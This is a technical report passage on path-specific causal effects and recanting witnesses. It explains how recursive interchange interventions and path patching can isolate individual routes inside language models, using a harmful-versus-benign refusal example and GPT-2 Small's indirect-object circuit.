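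Ilya Shpitser, one of Avin's co-authors, extended the theorem to such cases in 2013. Steen and Vansteelandt explain his criterion in terms of districts. A district is a set of measured variables linked by hidden common causes, either directly or in a chain. A district recants if A sends it one value along a chosen route and the other value along a route that is not chosen, even if the values go to different members. Here M and Y form a district that recants, because M receives 0 from A and Y receives 1. To apply the test, one removes A and keeps only Y and the variables that affect it. A path-specific effect is identifiable if the total effect is identifiable and no district recants. If any district recants, no formula for the effect exists.

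Whether a hidden cause makes a path-specific effect unidentifiable depends on which variables it affects. In the job-search trial, take the route from the workshop to employment to depression, without the part that runs through confidence. A hidden cause of both confidence and depression leaves this effect identifiable, because both receive the same value from A. A hidden cause that employment shares with either depression or confidence makes it unidentifiable. The researchers measured participants' depression, previous occupation and financial strain before the trial began. Adjusting for such variables can split a district, provided that the treatment doesn't affect them.

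Another way to avoid the conflict is to measure a variable L that carries the whole effect of the treatment A on the mediator M and affects Y only through M. L, which is in a district of its own, then receives the value 0, and M and Y no longer receive conflicting values from A. Steen and Vansteelandt are wary of this strategy because L must share no hidden cause with either M or Y, and variables that carry an entire effect are rare.

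An effect that is identifiable in a whole population may not be identifiable in a subgroup, as Malinsky, Shpitser and Richardson (2019) point out in *A Potential Outcomes Calculus for Identifying Conditional Path-Specific Effects*. Suppose M and Y have separate hidden coins, U₁ and U₂, instead of the shared coin U. Before the trial, the researchers record a trait C that is 1 when the two coins match. Across the whole population, Y(1, M(0)) is then 1 half the time in both models. Among people with C = 1, however, the coins are equal, as in the previous example, so Y(1, M(0)) is always 1 in the first model and always 0 in the second. Selecting people by C links the two coins, which were independent. Malinsky and colleagues provide an algorithm that finds a formula for the effect in a subgroup whenever one exists. Their motivating questions include how a drug works in people who had an adverse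 reaction to it, and whether gender directly affects hiring within a particular group.

### An assumption that no experiment can check

Even when there is no recanting witness and no hidden cause that an experiment could detect, the formulas depend on an assumption about values that never occur together. With one mediator, the formula for the natural direct effect requires M(0), the mediator without treatment, to be independent of Y(1, m), the outcome with treatment when the mediator is set to m. This assumption, which statisticians call cross-world independence, follows from the independent noise terms in the theorem, but nobody can test it because no person is both treated and untreated.

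Two models can give the same results in every experiment but differ in Y(1, M(0)), the outcome under treatment when M takes the value it would have had without treatment. In the first model, U and V are separate coin tosses. Without treatment, M = U and Y is an unrelated coin toss. With treatment, M = V, and Y is 1 if M matches U. The second model is the same except that, with treatment, Y is 1 if M matches a third coin. In both models, M and Y look like independent coin tosses among treated and untreated people alike, and Y is still a coin toss if somebody sets M. No experiment gives any sign of a common cause. Yet Y(1, M(0)) is always 1 in the first model, since M(0) equals U, and is 1 only half the time in the second.

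Assuming independent noise terms rules out the first of these models, because U appears in the equations of two variables. James Robins had proposed a weaker kind of causal model, which makes assumptions only about what happens within a single experiment. It permits both of these models, so even the natural direct effect is not identifiable under it without further assumptions. Robins and Thomas Richardson later argued for this weaker approach on the grounds that a scientific claim should not depend on something no trial could verify.

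A defender of independent noise can reply that the first model is contrived, because it requires a factor that influences the mediator only in untreated people and the outcome only in treated people. Such a factor does seem unusual, though a gene could affect both whether people take aspirin without the drug and whether the drug works for them. In any case, no experiment can expose a violation of cross-world independence, whereas a trial that randomises the mediator can expose a violation of the more familiar assumption that M and Y have no common cause within each treatment group.

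The recanting witness remains a problem even if we accept the assumption. The original coin models satisfy it because U appears only in the equation for Z, but their target-route effects still differ.

### Splitting the cause

Robins and Richardson also suggested a way to avoid assumptions about two worlds. As Steen and Vansteelandt explain, it divides the treatment into two parts that normally come together but could in principle be given separately. One part acts only on the mediator and the other only on the outcome. Y(1, M(0)) is then the outcome for a person who receives the second part without the first, which a trial could observe.

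Placebo trials work this way. Taking a drug involves a chemical, which acts on the illness, and the knowledge that one is being treated, which raises the patient's expectations. Researchers give everyone a pill without telling anyone which kind it is, so they can vary the chemical without changing patients' expectations. They don't need to measure the expectations. The method fails if patients can work out from the side effects what they are taking, so some trials use placebos that imitate the side effects. Steen and Vansteelandt find it hard to imagine a part of the job-search workshop that would affect only employment or only mental health.

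An edge-expanded graph gives each arrow that leaves the cause its own copy of the cause, so researchers can set the copies separately. If each copy acts only along its own arrow, setting them separately gives the original path-specific effect without a cross-world assumption. If the copies have always had the same value in the data, researchers must still rule out hidden common causes of the mediator and the outcome before they can compute the effect.

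But this approach fails when there is a recanting witness. In the coin models, only one arrow from A has any effect, so splitting A achieves nothing. More generally, any part of A that changes Z changes it for everything that depends on Z. We could split Z and set the part that acts on M to 1 and the part that acts on Y to 0, but this measures the effect of a route that starts at Z. To recover the effect of A, we would have to set one part to each person's own Z(1) and the other to the same person's Z(0). We can't do this for a person, but we can run a network on both prompts and save both values.

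### Replacing the missing pairing

Other statisticians have kept A as the cause and changed the quantity they estimate. In 2023, Iván Díaz proposed replacing one of the witness's two values with a recanting twin, a random draw from the values of Z among people with the same background characteristics. The effect along the target route is then the change in Y when M receives the person's own Z(1) instead of their own Z(0), while Y receives a random draw of Z(0). In the formula with φ, this replaces the unknown joint probability of Z(0) and Z(1) with the product of their separate probabilities, which a trial can estimate.

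In the coin models, the random draw matches M half the time, whichever of the two values M receives. The recanting-twin effect of the target route is therefore 0 in both models, although the original effect is −1 in the second. The other route through Z also has a recanting-twin effect of 0. Díaz's method divides the total effect into four route effects and a fifth term that signals a witness. In the second model, all five are 0, even though A changes Z for every person.

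Le and colleagues point out that a route which does nothing for anyone always has a recanting-twin effect of 0. A nonzero effect is therefore evidence that the route does something, but the coin models show that a route with an effect of 0 may still do something. If the route pushes everyone in the same direction, the recanting-twin effect also has the same sign as the original path-specific effect.

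The two kinds of effect agree much less reliably when people respond in different directions. Le and colleagues simulated models with a continuous M in four scenarios, with 320 combinations of parameters in each. Depending on the scenario, the two kinds of effect ranked the four routes differently in 37.5% to 59.7% of the combinations, and had opposite signs for the route through both mediators in 18.4% to 36.7%. The rankings differed more often as the correlation between Z(0) and Z(1) became more negative, and the second coin model is the extreme case. The fifth term did not predict either kind of disagreement. These percentages don't measure how often the methods would disagree in practice, because the parameters did not come from real studies. For outcomes with two values, Le and colleagues also derive limits on how far apart the two effects can be, and researchers can calculate these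 limits from their own data.

*Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality*, by Gong and Zhu (2021), arrives at a similar idea from a philosophical account of causation as a transfer of information, in which every arrow passes on the value of the variable at its tail. To intervene on a route, Gong and Zhu copy each variable along it. The copies receive the new value through the route and the ordinary values through all other arrows. This definition allows graphs with loops, and the effect is identifiable whether or not there is a recanting witness.

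It is identifiable because the copies also receive fresh noise. In the coin models with A = 0, the copy of M follows a new coin toss, while Y still receives Z from the old one. The copy and Z match half the time in both models, so Y is 1 half the time, which was neither model's original answer. The same happens if we send the value 0 along the route, which should change nothing when A is already 0, so the new toss, not A, causes the drop from 1 to a half. Comparing the two interventions removes this artefact but leaves an effect of 0 in both models, as with recanting twins.

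Gong and Zhu also argue against the older definition. They find it odd that an effect can be identifiable when researchers ignore a variable but not when they record it, because more information should not make things worse. But ignoring a witness does not remove its noise, so recording it only shows the source of a difficulty that was already there. When the coin trial left out Z, the coin became a hidden common cause of M and Y, and the direct effect was still not identifiable.

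An independent draw is useful for some questions, such as what would happen if a policy gave people a typical level of confidence instead of their own, but it does not describe how a cause works within a person. For the effect they define in *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses*, Wu, Bai and Cui (2026) require the witness to have the same value for a given person wherever it appears, because separate draws would break the link between that person's mediator and outcome.

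### Proxies for a hidden witness

Wu and colleagues address the case in which researchers can't measure the witness. In the HIV study, for example, they might have no direct record of toxicity, only a blood test and a symptom questionnaire that each reflect it. The method needs two such proxies. The first must add no information about adherence or the outcome once we know the true toxicity, the treatment and the patient's background. The second must depend on the treatment, on adherence and on the first proxy only through toxicity and background. Both must also vary enough to capture the differences in toxicity, so if toxicity has five levels, each proxy needs at least five.

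The first of their three methods follows the formula for the HIV study from right to left. Among people with A = 0, researchers look for a function of the second proxy and adherence that has the same average as the outcome at every value of the first proxy and adherence. Among people with A = 1, they look for a function of the second proxy alone that has the same average as the earlier function at every value of the first proxy. Then they average this new function over people with A = 0. Under the assumptions about the proxies, the functions have the right averages at each unobserved level of toxicity, though they need not match the outcome for any individual.

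For the route A→M→Y, this method recovers the original path-specific effect, though it still relies on cross-world independence. Toxicity is not a recanting witness for that route because it keeps its A = 0 value everywhere, and the effect would already have been identifiable if the researchers had measured toxicity. The method does not recover the effect through both toxicity and adherence, or the combined effect of all routes through adherence. Better measurement would not make these effects identifiable. In the coin models, the researchers observe Z perfectly for every person and still can't tell whether the effect is 0 or −1.

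## Which interchange interventions can isolate a route

Researchers can run a language model on the benign request, run it again on the harmful one, and save both values of H. They can therefore calculate the effect of the target route despite a recanting witness. They must insert the saved values in the right order, because a patch that copies values directly from one ordinary run into the other can't activate the target route alone.

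### Why a network can supply both values

The argument has three premises:

1. Researchers know every function in the network.
2. The prompt fixes every value in the forward pass.
3. Researchers can save any internal value and insert it into another run.

If all three hold, researchers can compute every path-specific effect on the network's computational graph, with or without a recanting witness. We can compute the variables in the same order as the network does. Each variable needs at most two values, which are its value on the base prompt and its value when the selected arrows carry the change. To get the second value, we give the variable's function the changed values of its parents along selected arrows and their base values along the rest. We already have both values for each parent because parents come earlier in the order. We continue until we reach Y. A recanting witness is a variable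 for which we use both values.

In the proof by Avin and colleagues, researchers know the graph but not the functions, so two different models can fit the same data. Lorenz and Tull (2026) observe in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* that interpretability researchers, by contrast, know the detailed model perfectly. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states more generally that a fully specified causal model directly determines the answers to counterfactual questions.

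Because the forward pass contains no noise, running the same prompt twice gives the same values, apart from tiny rounding differences on some hardware. Each pair of prompts therefore gives one H(0) and one H(1), and researchers can list these pairs, whereas in the coin models they did not know how Z(0) and Z(1) pair up within each person.

People can't start over in this way. *Counterfactual Realizability* (Raghavan and Bareinboim, 2025) assumes that a unit, such as a patient, can go through each causal mechanism at most once. An antidote might reverse a drug's effects, but the patient could have developed a tolerance, so a second treatment would amount to a test on a different patient.

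From this assumption they work out what researchers could measure directly by setting the value that each arrow carries. Suppose auditors suspect that a speeding-camera model penalises red cars. They can measure the direct effect of colour by recolouring a blue car in the footage, so that the model receives a red car although the other drivers on the road reacted to a blue one. No experiment of this kind works, however, for a quantity that requires the same variable under two conditions, as the target route requires both H(0) and H(1). In a network, researchers can run the mechanism behind H as often as they like, so they can obtain both values.

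Shpitser and Pearl (2012) note in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* that experiments alone also can't identify some simpler counterfactuals, such as the joint distribution of a person's outcomes with and without a treatment. For a network, the corresponding joint distribution can be measured with two runs per pair of prompts.

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) is one of two recent papers that seem to disagree with the argument. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues point out that the residual stream gives every component a bypass, and that a recanting witness prevents researchers from recovering a path's effect from standard experiments. This is true of experiments that reveal only how common each value is under each condition, but not of repeated runs of a known network. They show this themselves by proving that inserting a component's source value into a run on the base prompt gives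 the path-specific effect through that component, with its bypass blocked.

The other, *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), is a position paper on causality in interpretability. It argues that researchers mostly can't verify what a model would have output for the same prompt under an intervention that nobody made. But if the intervention is a patch to a component, they can run it and observe the output. The prompt fixes everything that the patch doesn't touch, so the patched run is the counterfactual. The paper adds that a counterfactual requires specifying what stays fixed, which selecting the arrows does. Its doubts apply more strongly to claims about concepts. A patch can show what would have happened if a direction had a different strength without showing that the direction represents harmful intent.

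The argument also requires access to the model's internals. Someone who can only send messages to a chatbot can't save or insert anything.

### What flat interventions can reach

Geiger and colleagues define interchange interventions for any number of source prompts. Take source prompts s₁ to sₖ and separate sets of variables V₁ to Vₖ. The model runs on the base prompt, while each set is held at the value it has in an unpatched run on its own source prompt:

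Vⱼ ← Vⱼ(sⱼ), for j = 1 to k

An interchange intervention with more than one source prompt is a multi-source intervention. We can call any such intervention flat because every value it inserts comes from an ordinary run.

A flat intervention is enough when there is only one mediator, because computing either the natural direct or indirect effect requires copying just one value from an ordinary run.

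For the target route, the obvious attempt is to run the benign request with R from the harmful run and H from the benign run. This produces

Y(0, H(0), R(1, H(1)))

but we want R(0, H(1)) in the last place. The copied R also carries what the harmful request contributed through X→R, which is why the earlier patch to R gave 4 in both model A and model B instead of 3 and 1.

Other flat interventions don't solve the problem. In Y(a, H(b), R(c, H(d))), the switch d controls the target route. If we copy R from an ordinary run, c and d are equal, because that run had only one prompt. If we leave R alone, it is computed from the base prompt and whatever value H has in that run, so c = a and d = b. Flat interventions with these two prompts can therefore produce only ten of the sixteen settings. A third prompt would help only if it happened to give R the value R(0, H(1)).

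| Route switched on alone | Recanting witness | Flat intervention that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| X→Y | None | Harmful request, with H and R from the benign run |
| X→H→Y | H | Benign request, with H from the harmful run and R from the benign run |
| X→R→Y | None | None |
| X→H→R→Y | H | None |

A flat intervention fails when a variable in the middle of the graph must be computed from a mixture of inputs that no ordinary run contains. Isolating the target route X→R→Y requires computing R from the benign request and the H of the harmful one. The recanting witness does not cause this failure. Data from people could identify the effect of X→R→Y, although no flat intervention isolates this route, while a flat intervention can isolate X→H→Y, whose effect such data could not identify.

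We can run the benign request with the harmful H twice, once with R free to respond and once with R held at its benign value, and subtract one flat result from the other. The difference measures the target route's effect with X→H→Y already switched on. This gives the correct answer in model A (3) and model B (1). In the multiplication example, where R = X + H and Y = R·H, the difference is 1, although the target route alone has no effect on the benign request. The other three routes can be on or off in eight combinations, and differences between flat interventions cover only two of them.

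### Three runs for one route

The missing value, R(0, H(1)), exists only in a patched run, so we have to perform that run and save R from it. Geiger and colleagues call the result a recursive interchange intervention. At depth 0 it is a flat intervention. At depth m + 1, each set of variables takes the value it has when the model runs on its source prompt with another intervention, iⱼ, of depth m in place:

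Vⱼ ← Vⱼ(sⱼ, with iⱼ in place)

The target route needs depth 1, which takes three runs:

1. Run the harmful request and record H. This gives H(1).
2. Run the benign request with H replaced by H(1), and record R. This gives R(0, H(1)).
3. Run the benign request again, replace only R with the value from run 2, and read Y.

H is not patched in run 3, so Y receives H(0) from the benign request and R(0, H(1)) from the patch, as the definition requires. The effect is Y in run 3 minus Y in an unpatched benign run.

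| Value recorded | Model A | Model B | Multiplication example |
|---|---|---|---|
| H in run 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| R in run 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Y in run 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Y in an unpatched benign run | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third run has to start afresh because reading Y in run 2 would give us the effect of an ordinary patch of H, which activates two routes. In run 3, the only consequence of the patch that remains is the change in R.

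We swap the two requests to measure how much the refusal would weaken without the target route. We record H on the benign request, run the harmful request with that H to get R(1, H(0)), and then run the harmful request again, replacing only R with this value. This reproduces the earlier fall from 2 to 1 in the multiplication example. Y falls from 8 to 5 in model A and from 8 to 7 in model B.

Run 2 lets H influence R through any component between them. That suits the refusal graph, where the arrow H→R stands for all of those components. If the graph also had a node for "this breaks a rule" between H and R, and we wanted only the effect that bypasses it, we would hold that node at its benign value during run 2. Geiger and colleagues define path patching as a recursive interchange intervention that includes such frozen variables. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) also holds chosen components at the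 values they take on the prompt where the run starts. It calls them witnesses, a term from another branch of causality research that is unrelated to recanting witnesses.

### Patching a direction

H and R are strengths along directions, so runs 2 and 3 must change one number and leave the rest of the vector alone. A distributed interchange intervention does this. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes the steps: rotate the base and source vectors into new coordinates, swap the coordinates of interest, and rotate back before the forward pass continues. For a single direction, this amounts to the earlier formula for setting a feature's strength, with the source run supplying the new strength. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) give a general version in which several source prompts each supply a different part of the vector. Write h(b) for the vector on the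 base prompt and h(sⱼ) for the vector on source prompt sⱼ. If Pⱼ projects onto the part that comes from source sⱼ, and P₀ projects onto whatever remains, the new vector is

P₀h(b) + P₁h(s₁) + … + Pₖh(sₖ)

The parts must be at right angles to each other, so that replacing one leaves the others unchanged.

A rotation loses no information, so the network computes the same thing in the new coordinates. Lorenz and Tull formalise this by translating the network into an equivalent model with new variables, intervening there and translating back. The three-run procedure therefore remains exact for directions, as long as we keep the rest of each vector as a separate variable.

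Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a vector as a much longer list of features with only a few active at a time, are less precise. Geiger and colleagues note that in practice the reconstruction never matches the original vector perfectly. Replacing the vector with its reconstruction therefore changes the network slightly. Adding the reconstruction error back restores the original vector, but the error then becomes another variable through which the prompt can influence refusal, and nobody knows what it represents.

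### The number of runs

Isolating a route with n variables between X and Y takes n + 1 runs. One run on the source prompt supplies the first variable, each later variable needs another run, and the last run gives Y. An unpatched run for comparison brings the total to n + 2. If the route skips some variables in the graph, we must also hold those at their base values, which the comparison run provides.

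The number of runs needed to isolate a single route therefore grows only in proportion to its length. The number of routes is a much bigger obstacle. Routes that begin the same way can share runs, because the last run for one route can also supply the next value for any longer route that continues from it, if we record each later component's response before resetting it to its base value. Each additional route then takes one more run, but covering all the routes through the blocks of GPT-2 Small would still take about 17 million runs for each pair of prompts.

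Patching arrows can shorten the procedure. Geiger and colleagues describe an intervention in which a component receives stored values along some of its incoming arrows and current values along the others. After one source run and one base run, a single further run can send the changed value along every arrow of the route and base values along all other arrows. This takes three runs, including the one for comparison, however long the route is. The node-by-node procedure takes twelve runs for a route with ten intermediate variables.

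This shortcut works when each arrow is a connection between two components of the network. In the refusal graph, H→R and H→Y each stand for many components, and some of these may belong to both arrows. For example, an attention head may receive H and affect both R and Y. R must receive the head's output for H(1), but Y must also receive its output for H(0). The head has only one output per run, so we have to compute it twice, as we do in runs 2 and 3.

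### Random choices in the reply

In the refusal graph, Y is a difference between two log-probabilities, which a single forward pass determines. But a user sees a whole reply, and a chatbot usually samples each token from the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different replies. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) uses this variation by patching activations between two runs of the same prompt, one that gave a correct answer and one that gave a false one.

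One way to remove the randomness of sampling tokens during patched runs is to hold the reply fixed and measure probabilities. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) runs a model on two versions of a prompt with the same response text, patches activations from one run into the other, and measures how much this closes the gap between their output probabilities. Patching the filler tokens and the question together closed 16.2% of the gap in Gemma-4-E4B-it and 19.3% in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B.

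Alternatively, we can treat the random numbers as part of the input. If every run uses the same seed, the sampler receives the same random numbers, and the whole reply is again a fixed function of the prompt and the seed. We can then compute the path-specific effect even for a long reply.

The answer may still depend on how the sampler turns random numbers into tokens. Suppose "Sure" has a probability of 51% on one prompt and 49% on another, and "I can't" has the rest. The sampler draws a number between 0 and 1, then adds up probabilities down a list of tokens and picks the one that takes the total past that number. If it always lists "Sure" first, the same draw gives the two prompts different openings 2% of the time. If it lists the more probable token first, the openings always differ. But both samplers produce each opening with the same frequency on each prompt, so collecting replies could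 not distinguish them.

*Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) argues that no experiment can refute a choice of how to match random outcomes across two worlds. When a sampled token lies on both the target route and another route, this choice can change the effect, as the pairing of Z(0) and Z(1) did in the coin models. Researchers have the sampler's code, so they can still compute the effect for that sampler. But a claim about the model itself should not depend on the order in which a sampler lists tokens, so researchers have good reason to measure probabilities where possible.

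### Sources that don't match the base prompt

The three-run procedure takes H(1) from the harmful counterpart of the benign request, but many studies insert other values. Geiger and colleagues list replacing a value with zeros, an average over many prompts, a version with added noise, or the value from a different input. Causal scrubbing, which tests whether a proposed circuit is sufficient, takes its replacement values from randomly drawn source prompts.

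To see what this changes, we can turn the coin models into networks. U is now a property of the prompt instead of a coin toss, for example 0 for a letter to a landlord and 1 for a letter to a neighbour, with equal numbers of each. As before, M copies Z, and Y is 1 if M and Z match. A is now the change in the request, and it still flips Z only in the second network. We send M a replacement value for Z, while Y still receives Z from the base prompt.

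| Value of Z sent to M | Average effect in the first network | Average effect in the second network |
|---|---|---|
| From the matching source prompt | 0 | −1 |
| From a random source prompt | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Average over all source prompts | −1 | −1 |

Only the matching source prompt distinguishes the two networks. With a random source, M often receives the value for a neighbour while Y receives the value for a landlord. The −1/2 comes entirely from this mismatch, because we would get the same result if we took Z from a random benign prompt and left A out. With an average, M is 1/2, which never equals Z, so Y is always 0. The identification problem returns here because the experimenter has discarded the pairing, which the network could have supplied.

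As with data from people, using an average introduces no error if the whole model is a weighted sum. Random sources can also be useful for measuring what happens when a component receives no information about the particular prompt. This quantity differs from the path-specific effect, and a paper that reports it should make the distinction clear.

Matching prompts also requires choosing a counterpart. The benign counterpart to the letter that threatens a landlord could be one that thanks the landlord or one that asks about the rent, and the route's effect may differ between them. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition to locate circuits and causal variables in language models. Its benchmark fixes the counterfactual prompt for each original in advance, so all entrants face the same comparison. This makes the results consistent, but it doesn't make the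 chosen counterparts the only correct ones.

### Coarse variables bring the problem back

The remaining objection is about variables that only roughly summarise the network's activations. The argument here adapts the coin models and is original to this report.

Suppose researchers describe H only as "low" or "high", and the label correctly separates benign requests from harmful ones. The underlying activation has four possible values: 0 and 1 count as low, and 2 and 3 count as high. Whether the value is odd or even depends on U, the recipient of the letter, which has nothing to do with harm. Now take two networks:

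- First network: H = U on a benign request and 2 + U on its harmful counterpart
- Second network: H = U on a benign request and 3 − U on its harmful counterpart
- Both networks: R = 1 if the H that R receives is odd, otherwise R = 0. Y = 1 if R gives the right answer for the H that Y receives, otherwise Y = 0.

A researcher who works with the labels sets H to "high" by copying it from a randomly chosen prompt with that label. In both networks, R is then 0 or 1 equally often and Y is always 1, just as in an unpatched run. If the researcher sets R, Y is 1 half the time. Sending a random "high" value to R alone also makes Y 1 half the time, so none of these experiments distinguishes the networks.

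The three-run procedure with matching prompts distinguishes the two networks. In the first network, the harmful request has the same parity as its benign counterpart, so R still gives the right answer for the H that Y receives, and the target route has no effect. In the second, the harmful request has the opposite parity, so R gives the wrong answer and Y falls from 1 to 0. The detail the label omits plays the same role as the coin in the two-model proof. Joshi and colleagues ask whether anyone can construct tasks in which interventional and counterfactual answers provably diverge, and this pair of networks is a small example.

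Interchange intervention accuracy, a common test of coarse variables, would not reveal the problem. It is the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that a simplified model predicts. In both networks, copying H from any prompt into any other leaves Y at 1, so a simplified model in which the label never affects Y scores 100%. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) points out that this score uses only the simplified model's output and ignores its variables, mechanisms and causal graph. *PLOT* (2026) warns that a high score supports the proposed correspondence on the tested prompts but doesn't by itself establish an exact one.

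In real models, the match is often incomplete. Wu, Geiger and colleagues asked Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, whether a price fell within a given range. They compared its activations with four simple algorithms that each solve the task perfectly. The two that check the price against the limits of the range scored at least 85%, which was Alpaca's own accuracy on the task. The other two, one that uses the midpoint of the range and one that treats the range as a single unit, peaked at around 72%. For those two, even randomly chosen directions scored about 60%. A score of 72% could therefore come from a variable that captures only part of the computation, and the part it misses may affect several later variables.

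To check whether the missing detail matters, researchers can insert several activations with the same label and see whether R or Y changes. In the example, replacing an H of 0 with an H of 1 changes R, although both values count as low. If neither R nor Y changes across the activations with a given label, the label captures everything in H that affects them, and any source prompt with the right label will do. Otherwise, researchers should compute the effect from the full activations for each matched pair of prompts, and only then group the results by label.

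## Path patching: the procedures and what each one estimates

The name "path patching" covers several procedures that replace what one component sends to another and leave its other connections alone. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the name for an experiment that switches a large set of routes at once. Barez and colleagues now use it for replacing the value on a single connection, which switches a different set of routes. Few of these procedures isolate one route, so a path patching result is hard to interpret until we know which routes carried the source value.

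### Mary, John and twenty-six attention heads

Wang and colleagues wanted to find the parts of GPT-2 Small that work out who receives something in a sentence. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and the sentence breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. John, the subject, appears twice, so a simple algorithm can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the repeated one and outputting the other.

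To measure performance, they subtracted the model's score for "John" from its score for "Mary". This difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, and the model scored the indirect object higher 99.3% of the time. Researchers still use the task as a test bed. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 Small completed 79.7% of its prompts correctly. That lower figure may reflect stricter scoring, since a model can score "Mary" above "John" and still score another word above both.

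An attention head has three inputs, called queries, keys and values. It sets its attention weights by comparing the query vector at the current position with the key vectors at that position and each earlier one, then uses those weights to mix the value vectors. A change in the query or key therefore affects where the head attends, and a change in the value affects what it copies.

Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that do most of the work and sorted them into seven groups:

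| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 4 | Produce a similar signal by attending to the token after the first "John" |
| S-Inhibition | 4 | Bring the signal to the end of the sentence and reduce the Name Movers' attention to "John" |
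| Name Mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" from the end of the sentence and copy the name to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Copy the name if the researchers disable the Name Movers |

### One sender, several receivers

To find these heads, Wang and colleagues chose one head as the sender and one or more inputs as receivers. A receiver could be the query, key or value input of another head, or the final state of the residual stream. The base prompt was a sentence like the one above. The source prompt used the same template with three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated. The procedure takes four runs:

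1. Run the source prompt and save the sender's output.
2. Run the base prompt and save the output of every head.
3. Run the base prompt again with the sender's output from run 1 and every other head frozen at its output from run 2. Recompute the feedforward layers and the normalisation steps, and record what would arrive at each receiver.
4. Run the base prompt once more, replace only the receivers with the recorded values, let everything after them respond, and read the difference between the two names' scores.

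This is a recursive interchange intervention because run 4 inserts values that exist only in the patched run 3. Freezing the heads removes every route from the sender to a receiver that passes through another head. Routes that pass only through one or more feedforward layers remain, because run 3 recomputes those layers. Wang and colleagues count these routes as direct.

Disabling any one feedforward layer except the first left performance good, but disabling all the feedforward layers after the first made the model unable to do the task. A "direct" effect between two heads may therefore depend on computations in these layers that nobody has examined.

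The bundle also includes many routes before the sender and after the receivers, because the sender's output from run 1 reflects everything that reached it from the source prompt, and run 4 lets the change in a receiver spread through any later component. The result is the path-specific effect of all routes that pass through the sender and reach a receiver without another head in between. If there are several receivers, routes from one receiver into another are also excluded, because run 4 overwrites the second receiver with a value computed while the first was frozen.

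Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. With the final residual stream as receiver, patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 greatly reduced the score difference, and patching 10.7 and 11.10 greatly increased it. (Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, counting both from 0.) They called the first three heads Name Movers and the other two Negative Name Movers. They then used the Name Movers' queries as receivers and found four S-Inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8. With the values of those heads as receivers, they found the Duplicate Token and Induction heads, and with the keys of the Induction heads as receivers, they found the Previous Token heads.

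Each step tested one link in the chain, but none measured the effect of the complete route from the first "John" through a Previous Token head, an Induction head, an S-Inhibition head and a Name Mover to the output. That effect can be zero even when every link is real, as in the refusal example with a threshold.

Further experiments provided some evidence that information does pass along several links. The S-Inhibition heads could tell the Name Movers which name to avoid, which position to avoid, or both. To separate these signals, Wang and colleagues patched the heads' outputs from source sentences that changed one signal at a time:

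- With random names in the same positions, the score difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45.
- With the right repeated name but its first position swapped with that of the indirect object, the score difference fell to −0.99, so the model preferred "John".

Across all six combinations of signals, the score difference was close to 2.31P + 0.99T. P is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the inverted one. T is 1 for the original name signal, 0 for a random one and −1 for the inverted one. The average error was 7% of the original score difference, so the effects of the two signals were approximately additive.

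Changing the position signal in the Duplicate Token and Induction heads caused at least 88% of the drop caused by changing it in the S-Inhibition heads. Changing only the name had less than 8% of the effect. The earlier heads therefore seem to supply the position signal that the S-Inhibition heads pass on. But this evidence comes from patching whole groups of heads, so it supports a chain of groups rather than a single route through particular heads.

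### A separate input for every route

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalised path patching to any set of routes from input to output. Their method gives each route its own copy of the input. The two-layer network from the start of the report computes

Y = x + f₀(x) + f₁(x + f₀(x))

and x appears in this formula four times, once for each route. Numbering the copies gives

Y = x₁ + f₀(x₂) + f₁(x₃ + f₀(x₄))

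If all four copies hold the same prompt, the output is unchanged. If x₄ holds the source prompt and the others hold the base prompt, only the route through f₀ and then f₁ carries the source value.

The graph is now a tree, in which no component sends its output to more than one place. The function f₀ appears twice, and the two copies can have different values. A tree contains no recanting witness, because each copy of a variable has only one path to the output. Building the tree requires splitting the variables between the cause and the output as well as the cause itself, which is possible because the network's functions are known. Splitting only the cause, as in a trial that separates a drug from the expectation of treatment, would not be enough.

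A hypothesis in this framework is a set of important routes. The important routes keep the base prompt, all the others receive the source prompt, and the output should stay the same if the hypothesis is right. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues measure how far it moves. Write G(x) for the ordinary output on a base prompt x, G(x′) for the ordinary output on a source prompt x′, and G_H(x, x′) for the output when only the important routes carry x. Then

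unexplained effect = average of δ(G(x), G_H(x, x′))

total effect = average of δ(G(x), G(x′))

proportion explained = 1 − unexplained effect / total effect

where δ measures how much two outputs differ. For single numbers it can be the absolute difference. For probability distributions it can be the KL divergence, which is zero only when they are identical. The proportion explained can be negative if the mixture of prompts disturbs the output more than the source prompt does.

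Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues identify G_H(x, x′) with a deterministic version of Pearl's path-specific effect. The routes they call unimportant are the ones that carry the change in Pearl's definition, so a test of a proposed circuit measures the effect of everything outside it. Subtracting G(x) gives the effect as a change in output, as earlier sections defined it. The measure δ then discards the direction of that change.

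In the multiplication example, the harmful request is the base prompt, where Y is 2, and the benign request is the source prompt, where Y is 0. Testing the hypothesis that only the target route matters gives a Y of 0, so the hypothesis explains 0% of the effect. Adding X→H→Y to the hypothesis raises the score to 50%, and adding X→R→Y as well raises it to 100%. Yet switching off the target route alone lowers Y from 2 to 1, so a route can score zero by itself even though the output depends on it. In model A, where effects add up, the target route alone keeps Y at 3 out of 8 and explains 37.5%, its share of the total.

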